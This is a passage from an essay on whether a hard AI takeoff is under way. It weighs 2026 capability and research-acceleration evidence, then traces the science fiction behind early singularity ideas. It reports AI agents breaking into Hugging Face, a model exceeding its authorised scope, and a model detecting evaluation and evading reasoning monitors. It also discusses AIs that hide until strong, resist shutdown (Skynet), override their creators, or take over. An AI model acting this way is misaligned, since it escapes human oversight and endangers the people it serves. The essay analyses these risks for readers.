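The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its page *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. It has risen fairly steadily since. The best score rose from 150 in August 2025, with OpenAI's GPT-5, to 167 in September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra. That is about 16 points a year, or 0.3 points a week. In a takeoff lasting days, the index should gain several years' worth of points within a week, and it has never done so.

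METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon". A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. METR's figures were 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, 214 minutes for GPT-5 (before a correction that lowered recent values by up to 20%) and at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. The post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every three and a half months, whereas before 2024 they grew threefold a year. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

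METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it would have trouble detecting either a slowdown or a takeoff. A system that could manage 20 hours of work and one that could manage 200 might get similar results.

Progress looks less dramatic on ordinary work. OpenAI estimated in the November 2026 instalment of *Research acceleration* that its agents succeeded at 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam thinks such figures are a better guide than benchmarks, which favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that the length of task OpenAI's agents can complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasters' charts imply. But the agents' success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks was only 13% in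 March, so performance on real work is also improving quickly, though over months.

### Jumps on one test

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar, game-like environments that people can solve without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported a best score of 0.5% when the benchmark was released in March 2026. On 3 September, it reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. The Epoch index stayed close to its trend over the same months.

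A smooth improvement can produce a jump like this. Suppose a task needs twenty correct steps in a row. A system that gets each step right 75% of the time completes the task 0.3% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 98% it succeeds 67% of the time. The rise looks sudden, although accuracy per step has improved by less than a third. The software around a model also affects its score. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard setup and, on the same day, 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context.

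OpenAI has described jumps that are harder to dismiss. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* summarises a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, about log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for over a year when it upgraded to a model that scored about 0.76. Answers to long-standing questions then began to arrive one after another. Pachocki wrote that it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be.

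This supports part of Yudkowsky's argument about thresholds, since a modest change in a continuous quantity brought a large new ability. It does not show that the new ability then produced the next one. The measure also misses gains from later stages of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from those later stages. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement.

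### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The evidence on self-improvement comes closest to early descriptions of a hard takeoff. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

Anthropic was more cautious about the effect on its overall pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the public version of Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's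 leading indicators.

METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The blogger thezvi quotes the main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and thought that the use of AI in research probably explained most of it.

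Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of its best internal model felt about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The two figures are compatible, because if AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes half as long. Waiting for experiments, which More stressed in 1998, would also limit the overall speedup. The staff may also have overestimated how much AI helped them.

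The table shows who produced each figure.

| Measure | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February, 26% in August | Anthropic, with ratings by its own models |
| Productivity of Anthropic staff with the best internal model | About 12 times the level without AI | The staff's own estimates, collected through polls and interviews |
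| Success of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour research tasks | 23% in March, 46% in October | OpenAI |
| Growth of Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR, from Anthropic's internal scores |

METR's estimate is the most independent of the four, but outsiders can't check most of it because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that the company was about to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. A reputation for accelerating research could help such a sale. However, METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, and Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company withheld the details because they could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, in a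 post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

The estimate could also be too high for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Chan and Huamani report two of METR's own caveats in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that the gains may apply only to tasks a computer can grade and that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress. Anthropic had also been behind OpenAI on Epoch's index. A company that is catching up improves faster than the frontier, so Anthropic's progress could double while the industry's best score stayed on trend. Another possible explanation is that Epoch's public figures omit the newest internal models, which METR was able to include.

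### How AI 2027 compares

AI 2027 is a scenario story, published in 2025, in which AI research automates itself. The team behind it now thinks reality is ahead of the story on one important measure, how much AI speeds up AI development. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. If that acceleration was a doubling, AI's part is 2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.7. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also arrive at 1.7 and calculate that this is five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive model.

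The forecasters all changed their forecasts and now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Their forecasts have changed a lot in one year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. The November revision relied more on METR's report than on any other source, so it is subject to the same uncertainty.

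Naam would grade AI 2027 differently. He finds that its projections for the length of real tasks AI can complete are well ahead of reality, and that the gap is widening. Both grades can be right, because AI could double the speed of research by helping people with thousands of short tasks while still being unable to do a long project alone.

### A faster pace is not yet a runaway

A research team that works twice as fast makes a year's worth of past progress in six months. But a runaway requires the pace itself to keep rising. One version of the AI 2027 team's model assumes that AI was multiplying the pace by 1.2 in May 2026 and by 1.7 in November. These figures do little to settle whether the pace will keep rising, as two ways of extending them show.

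If the pace rises by 0.5 every six months, it reaches 2.7 in November 2027. If the extra speed instead grows 3.5-fold every six months, as it did from 0.2 to 0.7, the pace reaches 9.6 by then, and a year's worth of past progress would still take 38 days. For the same progress to take one day, the pace would have to reach 365, which would take about two and a half years on the second path if nothing slowed it. Current figures are therefore compatible with a very fast takeoff later, but they don't show that one has begun.

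People are also still part of the loop. METR was told that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people and seldom through fully autonomous contributions. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run the company's models. In October 2026, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

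OpenAI's experience suggests that AI is not always the main cause of faster progress. Its models' log-perplexity improved much faster in 2026 than before, but the company attributed this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation.

### No project far ahead in public

By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were nearly level. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were "neck and neck" on Epoch's index. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were further behind but still competitive. On another composite index, from Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points in September. Xiaomi said that its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3, and two other open models were within three points of it.

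This fits Hanson's expectation that information leaks would keep rivals close together. But public rankings can't show how far ahead a company's unreleased models are. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three such models between July and October. If much of a laboratory's progress now comes from AI, its unreleased models may matter more to the race than those it sells.

Secrecy could therefore widen a lead, though theft could narrow it again. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trained a superhuman AI researcher, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the model itself.

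### Many warnings, slow alarms

The hard takeoff Vinge described in 2005 came "without obvious precursors". There were many possible precursors in 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at its Critical level for cybersecurity, able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model it had offered to outsiders that met its High threshold for AI self-improvement. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Pachocki hoped for a slowdown. Amodei publicly called for one the same month.

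OpenAI also paused some of its work. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, it stopped part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported, it paused the training of its latest models. Reuters reported that the company had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Yudkowsky's proposal for a controlled ascent had included automatic stops of this kind, but here people made the decision, and they had time to do so because events were moving over weeks.

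These warnings count against the idea that powerful AI would arrive with no visible signs, but they are weaker evidence that anyone would notice the start of a takeoff in time. The Hugging Face attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but according to OpenAI's incident report, the company only discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. A takeoff lasting "days or hours" could have finished by then.

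The warning about automated research took even longer. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published that judgement on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. In May, METR (2026) had also written that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

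Future warnings may be less reliable. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of detecting when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. If models behave differently under evaluation, tests that find no problems will be less reassuring than they were in 2025.

### What if the threshold is still ahead?

A defender of hard takeoff can accept all these measurements and argue that the decisive threshold is still ahead. Smooth progress below a threshold doesn't exclude a jump above it, and OpenAI's experience with mathematics shows that researchers can fail to predict where abilities will appear. METR also saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, although it had little confidence in this finding because its view had changed several times as it learned more.

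The smooth record does rule out thresholds at levels that AI has already passed. In both the 2001 glossary and Yudkowsky's 1998 model, a takeoff could begin below human level. Today's models can write most of a company's code and help with research-level mathematics, but they have not set off a takeoff. Anyone who still expects one has to place the threshold higher than those early texts suggested, perhaps at the point where AI can do all of the research without people.

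That version can be tested when a company reaches this point. The strongest evidence for a hard takeoff would be a series of equal gains across a broad set of tests, with the first taking months, the next weeks and the next days, without a matching increase in computing power. If a company automated nearly all its research and its pace then stayed at three or four times the old rate for a year, or rose only when it bought more computers, that would be strong evidence against one. Another leap on a single benchmark would be weak evidence either way. The test is fair only if people specify the threshold beforehand, because otherwise a defender can always move it above the latest model.

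The answer may come soon, but a fast takeoff wouldn't necessarily prove Yudkowsky right about sudden jumps. Christiano, who in 2018 expected a continuous takeoff, now considers very rapid progress likely. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift such dates greatly.

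## Which fictional catastrophes stand behind the descriptions?

The people who first described hard takeoffs read a lot of science fiction, and Vinge also wrote it. They used stories in four ways:

- as a picture of pace, to show how fast the change might come;
- as shorthand, with a novel's title in place of a longer description;
- as foils, meaning examples of mistakes they wanted readers to avoid;
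- as preparation for shock, to get readers used to a very strange future.

A citation proves that a writer used a story, but he may already have had the idea when he read it.

### Why novelists met the problem first

In his 1993 essay, Vinge suggested that science-fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel the singularity's effects. "Hard" science-fiction writers try to tell specific stories about what technology may do, and more and more of them "felt an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place superhuman beings millions of years ahead, as Olaf Stapledon did in *Star Maker*, but now their most careful extrapolations soon led to something unknowable. Vinge thought that even interplanetary empires belonged to a post-human age.

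Damien Broderick (2012), who had suggested new names for the Sysop, used a similar image in a philosophy journal. He wrote that if each wave of technology rises faster than the last, there is no pattern of reasoned expectation to map, only "opacity."

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on the singularity describes several ways novelists avoid depicting the event directly. They can stop the plot just before it, set the story long afterwards, or tell it through bystanders who remain more or less human. In Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters are in suspended animation when everyone else vanishes. These methods make the speed of a takeoff much easier to show than its workings, because a bystander can watch a city disappear overnight without understanding why. That may be one reason singularity writers used fiction to describe the pace of a takeoff and technical arguments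 to explain its mechanism.

Vinge relied heavily on fiction. Ten of the 32 numbered sources in his 1993 essay are stories or novels. In his 2005 talk, he listed four main paths to the singularity. He cited only fiction for two of them, intelligence amplification and networks of small devices, and three of the five works he cited for them were his own. He cited no technical work on such networks, although in 1998 he had called them the most likely route to a very hard takeoff.

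### "Blood Music" and change within hours

Greg Bear's "Blood Music" first appeared as a magazine story in June 1983, and he expanded it into a novel in 1985. As EBSCO's *Blood Music by Greg Bear* recounts, the bioengineer Vergil Ulam secretly alters white blood cells so that they work like computers. He loses his job at Genetron and injects himself with the cells. They become conscious, learn to communicate and begin to transform his body. His friend Edward Milligan sees the danger and kills Ulam, but the cells have already spread. In the novel, they absorb most of the living things in North America.

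Vinge cited "Blood Music" twice in 1993, once to illustrate "major changes happening in a matter of hours" and once in a list of works that showed how awareness of the coming "cataclysm" had spread since the 1960s. Two of the other three works in that list were his own. In 2005 he defined a hard takeoff as one lasting perhaps less than 100 hours, and "Blood Music" was still his only example.

The story fits that definition only if the takeoff is timed from the start of the rapid change, because Ulam's cells spend weeks developing inside him first. Vinge's hard takeoff also comes "without obvious precursors", which is true for the public in the story. But Genetron knows about the research, and Ulam notices that his body is changing and tells Milligan. None of them acts on the warning in time.

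Unlike computers, the cells can also make more of themselves out of ordinary matter, without a factory. To take an example that isn't in Bear's story, if one kilogram of such cells doubled in mass every hour, it would weigh more than all the people on Earth after 39 hours. Real cells run short of food and space long before that, but the arithmetic shows why a biological catastrophe in a story can plausibly spread across a continent in days. An AI would need something like the molecular machines in Yudkowsky's 2001 document to do the same. "Blood Music" therefore gives a vivid picture of a hard takeoff, but it leaves out the step from clever software to physical power, which More considered one of the hardest.

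### The first seven pages of *A Fire Upon the Deep*

Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* appeared in 1992, the year before his essay. It opens at a remote laboratory where human researchers are exploring an archive billions of years old. They follow its instructions in the hope of becoming rich, and revive an ancient superintelligence that the rest of the galaxy comes to know as the Blight. It grows in their machines for days while they gradually realise that something is wrong. Each hour becomes longer to it than all the time before. The researchers try to escape in secret, but by then it is less than an hour from full power. It kills almost all of them, but one ship gets away with a group of children on board.

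The Singularity Institute's 2001 document includes a reading list of fiction. *A Fire Upon the Deep* comes first, described as "Especially noteworthy for the first seven pages". The only explanation given is that the rest of the novel is slower. Yudkowsky's earlier comments suggest a further reason. In 1998, he complained that the Tines, the medieval aliens who occupy much of the book after the opening, were boring compared with its superintelligences.

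Yudkowsky took some of his terms from Vinge's novel. In Vinge's galaxy, superintelligence is possible only in an outer region called the Transcend, and the minds there are called Powers. Yudkowsky used "Power" in the same sense when he wrote that a full-fledged Power might be able to write a program that reached the singularity on a Mac Plus, a home computer from 1986. The "Transcend Point" in his model of self-improvement very probably comes from the novel too, though he didn't say so. He also credited the novel with an early version of the idea that greater intelligence helps produce still greater intelligence.

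The opening probably shaped his picture of a takeoff, though this is not certain. The Blight hides while it is weak and acts when it is nearly too strong to stop, much like the AI he described in 2021, which behaves well until it can conceal its whole plan. But an AI that wants to succeed would have reason to behave this way, so he could have reached the idea without the novel. The resemblance is also incomplete, because the researchers restore a superintelligence that already existed rather than build an AI that improves itself from human level. The opening therefore shows rapid growth and concealment but gives little detail on how a new mind could design a better one.

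### *Accelerando* as the slow example

Vinge chose Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), a novel assembled from earlier stories, as his example of fiction about a soft takeoff. It follows three generations of one family through the twenty-first century. Over several decades, artificial minds take planets apart and use the material to build a Matrioshka brain, a set of nested shells of computers around the Sun. Stross tells most of this through characters who can copy and revive themselves but still think more or less like people.

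Vinge had used the term "soft takeoff" since 1998, so *Accelerando* illustrated an idea he already had. In 2005 he said that a soft takeoff gave many reasons for hope, and he referred his audience to the two non-fiction books on his list, by Kurzweil and Moravec, without mentioning Stross. He did not explain the omission, but the novel's plot suggests a reason. People have decades to see the change coming, yet machines that grew partly out of automated companies and financial systems still take over the Solar System and drive the remaining humans away from the inner planets.

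Vinge's two examples, an infection for a hard takeoff and a long family history for a soft one, make it look as if there is nothing in between.

### A minute in *Prime Intellect*

Roger Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* describes a breakthrough that takes less than a minute. Prime Intellect is a self-aware computer that a programmer, Lawrence, built for the chip company ChipTec. Its chips use a poorly understood physical phenomenon, the "Correlation Effect", to communicate faster than light over short distances. Lawrence gave it a version of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, fictional rules that make a robot protect people, obey them and preserve itself, in that order of priority.

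The army wants a weapon, and ChipTec threatens to dismantle the computer unless it produces something useful. Prime Intellect asks for the company's secret test data on the Correlation Effect. With the data, it finds the flaw in quantum mechanics that human researchers had missed for years and works out how to teleport matter. It tests the theory by lifting Lawrence's briefcase into the air, then drops it because it forgets to hold it up. A moment later, it teleports a military adviser back to another building.

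The minute depends on a lot of earlier work. Prime Intellect had been thinking about the problem since Lawrence switched it on more than a month before, and people had already done the experiments. This agrees with More's point that a fast mind would still need results from the physical world. The story avoids the usual delay because the data is in a filing cabinet and the computer's chips happen to be able to rearrange matter.

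An early incident also warns of the catastrophe. After a man fires a rifle at Lawrence in a television studio, Prime Intellect refuses to let Lawrence appear in public again, and he cannot order it to change its mind. He considers deleting the association between television and snipers from its memory, but he is too proud of its first independent decision to do so. Later, the computer likewise gives everyone safety and immortality whether or not they want them, and Lawrence has no way to correct it.

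Williams's novel is very unlikely to have inspired the Sysop Scenario, although both involve a benevolent machine that takes control of matter and prevents people from harming one another. Williams wrote the novel in 1994 but did not put it online until 2002, and by then Yudkowsky had abandoned the Sysop. None of the early texts on hard takeoff mention the novel. Williams and Yudkowsky could have arrived at the same idea separately, by reading Asimov and thinking about what a very powerful computer might do.

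The documented influence is that of the singularity writers on Williams, rather than the reverse. In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, an essay on the novel's website, Williams judged his plot by their standards. He called Prime Intellect a "Seed AI" and blamed Lawrence for failing to separate its short-term goals from its "supergoals", the purposes that guide everything else it does. He did not have these terms when he wrote the book.

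Williams also doubted that a real singularity would go as far. A superintelligence might exploit physical effects that people have missed, but those effects would have to exist. He thought real machines would very likely level off closer to those in another of his stories, "Passages in the Void", which are as helpful as anyone could wish but whose knowledge and control are limited by the universe. A mistake of theirs leads to human extinction. He concluded that even well-meaning machines would need to manage risk carefully.

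*The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* found readers among programmers. A reviewer who signed as loucura! gave it eight out of ten on the technology site Slashdot. The novel may have shaped how some of those readers pictured a takeoff, but that could only have affected later discussions.

### Novels as labels

In 1998, Yudkowsky listed sixteen reasons why humans and superintelligences might share a world. He called them "Zone Barriers", after the regions in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, and said they included plausible and science-fictional ways to have the two "in the same world/novel". He gave each a rough plausibility rating and used story titles to sum up the results of ten of them.

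| Story | Outcome it stood for | Yudkowsky's rating |
|---|---|---|
| *Marooned in Realtime* (Vernor Vinge) | Superintelligences leave the universe and humans keep an untouched world | Moderate probability |
| *Permutation City* (Greg Egan) | Superintelligences keep a pact to give a tiny part of their capacity to the species that made them | Low probability |
| Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, *A Fire Upon the Deep* and *Permutation City* combined | People become superintelligent while archived versions of their old selves go on living | Low probability |
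| *Heaven's Reach* (David Brin) | Advanced minds move to places with extreme gravity, such as the edges of black holes | Slightly plausible |
| "The Gentle Seduction" (Marc Stiegler) | All of humanity is upgraded together | Very slightly plausible |
| *Aristoi* (Walter Jon Williams) | A few people with nanotechnology take control and give humanity a thousand-year pause | Very slightly plausible |
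| *Mother of Storms* (John Barnes) | Intelligence gets stuck a little above human level | Slightly plausible |
| *Mother of Storms* again | Intelligence has a basic upper limit | Not plausible |
| *Mother of Storms* again | Superintelligences live quietly and help only those who ask | Not plausible |
| *A Fire Upon the Deep* | Superintelligence works only at the edge of the galaxy | Not plausible |

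Yudkowsky could use these labels because his readers knew the books. He warned that the page was for people who had already taken a position on the issues, or had consciously refused to. He sometimes referred to a story with a single word, as when he added "Mailman" in brackets to a remark that a superhuman AI on inadequate hardware might be very slow. The Mailman, a character in Vinge's story "True Names", is a program that cannot think at human speed, so it answers messages only after long delays.

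This shorthand saved time but was easy to misread. *Mother of Storms* stood for three different outcomes, so anyone who said the future would be like the novel could have meant any of them. A reader who hadn't read it could not tell whether a label referred to the book's technology, politics or ending.

Yudkowsky also accepted only parts of *A Fire Upon the Deep*. He called its zones an "ad-hoc method" for putting mortals and Powers in the same story, and he could not see how they would exist outside science fiction. The Singularity Institute still recommended the novel's opening three years later. He also enjoyed inventing fictional explanations. In one, people at the centre of the galaxy were using up a substance needed for thought, which he named "eganite", presumably after Greg Egan. The page was partly a forecast and partly a set of notes for writers. One entry on its list came from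 a universe he had made up to involve Earth in a cosmic battle, and another included advice for novelists who wanted to spoil a paradise.

The list contains few catastrophes because it was meant to explain how people might survive alongside superintelligence. Elsewhere on the page, Yudkowsky wrote that "we're dead" if superintelligences need atoms and don't consider humans valuable, but he didn't mention a novel there.

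His last entry, the most surprising given his later views, covered superintelligences with "essentially arbitrary goals", possibly goals that humans had programmed. He rated this very slightly plausible and named no story for it, because he expected a superintelligent mind to replace arbitrary goals with rational ones. By 2004, when he imagined AIs whose only goal was to make paperclips or staples, arbitrary goals were central to his warnings. Since no story on the list represented that danger, it is hard to argue that he simply took it from the novels he had been reading.

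People who disliked the idea of a singularity had their own shorthand for it. A character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls it "the Rapture for nerds", after the belief that Christ will carry the faithful up to heaven. The phrase criticizes the singularity as a religious hope in technical language.

### Skynet and *The Matrix* as foils

Singularity writers cited some films mainly to disagree with them. The Singularity Institute's document has a short section on "accurate and inaccurate depictions" of AI. It describes *The Matrix*, the 1999 film in which machines keep humans in a simulated world, as an example of "Evil Hollywood AIs". Yudkowsky thought the film was excellent but did not find its machines "cognitively realistic".

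He objected to their human motives. Anger, contempt and the desire to dominate are complicated traits that evolved in people over millions of years. He argued that they would no more appear by themselves in a program than pizza would grow on palm trees. An AI could still be extremely dangerous without despising anyone.

The same document says that the enemy AIs in the *Terminator* films "don't have enough personality" to count as Evil Hollywood AIs. A shorter introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), groups *Terminator* with *The Matrix* without this distinction. It was written for newcomers, who might not have cared about the difference, but the longer document describes the films more accurately.

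In *Terminator 2*, the American military gives Skynet, a computer network, control of its strategic defences on 4 August 1997. Skynet learns at a geometric rate and becomes self-aware on 29 August. When its operators panic and try to switch it off, it starts a nuclear war. Its motive is more realistic than its reputation suggests. A machine does not need to hate people to resist being switched off, because being off would make almost any goal harder to achieve.

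The 25 days between activation and self-awareness are too long to count as a hard takeoff as Vinge described it in 2005, but they fit the LessWrong Wiki's later definition. None of the early texts cites the films to illustrate speed, although Yudkowsky had seen them by 2001.

In the cinema version of *Terminator 2*, the friendly robot seems to become more human just by spending time with humans. In a longer version, which includes scenes cut from the cinema release, a boy turns on the robot's ability to learn and tells it to copy human behaviour. Yudkowsky thought the cinema version was the better film, but that the longer one better explained why the robot changed.

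Writers also argued against Asimov's Three Laws. Vinge thought a willing slave with a thousand times a person's abilities was a wonderful idea, but that strict rules would make an AI less capable, so competition would favour machines without them. Yudkowsky objected that people who proposed such rules imagined an AI that secretly wanted something else and had to be held back. He wanted an AI that had no such wish to begin with. He also feared that this picture of AI would lead to bad regulation, because politicians would find "nonoverridable Asimov Laws" the most natural thing to legislate. In *Prime Intellect*, Williams showed that a machine might follow the laws faithfully and still ruin people's lives.

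Both sides still use the films as foils. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses *The Matrix* to illustrate a double mistake. People first assume that a machine must be cold and logical, then expect it to be disgusted by human emotion, although disgust is itself an emotion. The danger the page describes is instead that a superintelligence would understand what people want and not care.

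Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* starts from much the same point as Yudkowsky did in 2001, that AI did not evolve and so has no inborn urge to survive or dominate. But it reaches a far more reassuring conclusion, because the two disagree about whether a machine needs such an urge to be dangerous. Skynet's reaction to the off switch suggests that it doesn't, since a machine can protect itself as a means to some other goal. Rejecting the evil robot of the films therefore doesn't settle whether AI would be dangerous.

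### Preparing readers for shock

In its reading list, the Singularity Institute recommends Egan's *Diaspora* as "chiefly useful for dissipating future shock", the disorientation people feel when too much changes too quickly. The novel also figured in the case for a Sysop, but this recommendation is unrelated to takeoff speed. The institute adds that the book has no transhumans. A reader can get used to people who live as software before trying to imagine minds far beyond them. The SL4 mailing list, named after a shock level, reflects the same concern.

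Vinge had noticed that such ideas were becoming less shocking. When he started writing in the mid-1960s, he could easily find ideas that would take decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months. He saw this as a symptom of the approaching singularity, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

Nobody seems to have checked whether reading *Diaspora* made people better at judging claims about AI. It could help those who dismissed the subject only because it sounded strange, but not those who, like More, found the subject familiar and doubted that one step would follow from another.

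Most of the other fiction on the Institute's list is about the character of AIs and how people try to control them. Jack Chalker's *Well of Souls* novels include a powerful computer bound by Asimov-like rules. In James P. Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, researchers provoke a computer on a space station to find out whether people could still switch it off. Terry Pratchett's *Feet of Clay* has a golem called Dorfl, whose part in the plot Yudkowsky found heartwarming. He also recommended Bear's *Queen of Angels* for an AI called Jane. He left out Bear's "Blood Music", the one story Vinge chose to represent a hard takeoff, even though the same document includes "hard takeoff" in its glossary.

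### Where the influence is documented

The next table separates what the writers said about these works from effects that are merely probable.

| Work | Role | Documented use | Likely but undocumented |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Blood Music" | Picture of pace | Vinge cited it for change within hours in 1993 and as his hard takeoff in 2005 | It helped him settle on "less than 100 hours" |
| *A Fire Upon the Deep* | Picture of pace and shorthand | Yudkowsky borrowed its terms, and the Institute recommended its opening | It shaped his picture of a takeoff that stays hidden until the end |
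| *Accelerando* | Picture of pace | Vinge listed it under soft takeoff in 2005 | It gave his audience a clearer idea of a slow transition |
| *Prime Intellect* | None in the early debate | Williams compared it with later singularity theory | It affected how some programmers imagined a takeoff after 2002 |
| *The Matrix* | Foil | The Institute used it in 2001 as an example of unrealistic motives | It made human-like motives seem natural to the public |
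| *Terminator* films | Foil | *What is Friendly AI?* and Scientific American both argued against the popular image | They made sudden self-awareness easier to imagine |
| *Diaspora* | Preparation for shock | The Institute recommended it for this purpose | It made uploading seem more ordinary to list members |

Vinge's fiction is the hardest case because he was both the novelist and the forecaster. He had published a story about amplified intelligence in 1966 and an article on the coming singularity in 1983, nine years before *A Fire Upon the Deep*. By then he believed that superhuman minds would make the future unreadable, a serious problem for a writer who wanted to set human stories there. He solved it by inventing a galaxy where such minds could exist only in certain places. The forecast shaped the novel at least as much as the reverse.

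## Can an invented catastrophe support a forecast?

Vinge's forecast helped shape his novel, but many people reason in the opposite direction, from a story they remember to a belief about the future. Yudkowsky criticized this habit in his October 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. According to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*, he first used the phrase in a 2003 talk, two years after he had used a novel to help argue for a Sysop.

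Even so, he and people close to him have kept writing fiction about AI, including scenario stories, which describe an imagined future to inform or persuade, not only to entertain. Whether such a story deserves more weight than a film depends on what its authors use it to prove.

### The case against fictional evidence

Storytellers choose events for drama. Yudkowsky quoted Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning or a successor. Bostrom thought this might be much more probable than human heroes defeating an army of robots, but it would not be much fun to watch. The stories people remember therefore include too many long wars and too few sudden endings, which, if anything, would lead audiences to underestimate a hard takeoff.

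Yudkowsky did not think correcting for drama would be enough, because an author has to choose a single outcome at every point and can't write "I don't know", even though a character can be ignorant. He illustrated this with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. Readers then attach a short label, such as "*The Matrix*", to the whole bundle of choices, and it starts to look like one idea.

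He described the cost in terms of bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of possibilities that remain. To ask whether AIs will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, is to jump to "a 100-bit proposition" without the 98 bits needed to single it out. Ninety-eight bits would reduce 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely futures to four, and choosing among four is easy. Nearly all the work lies in getting down to four, and anyone who starts from the film skips it. (The 100 is only an illustration.)

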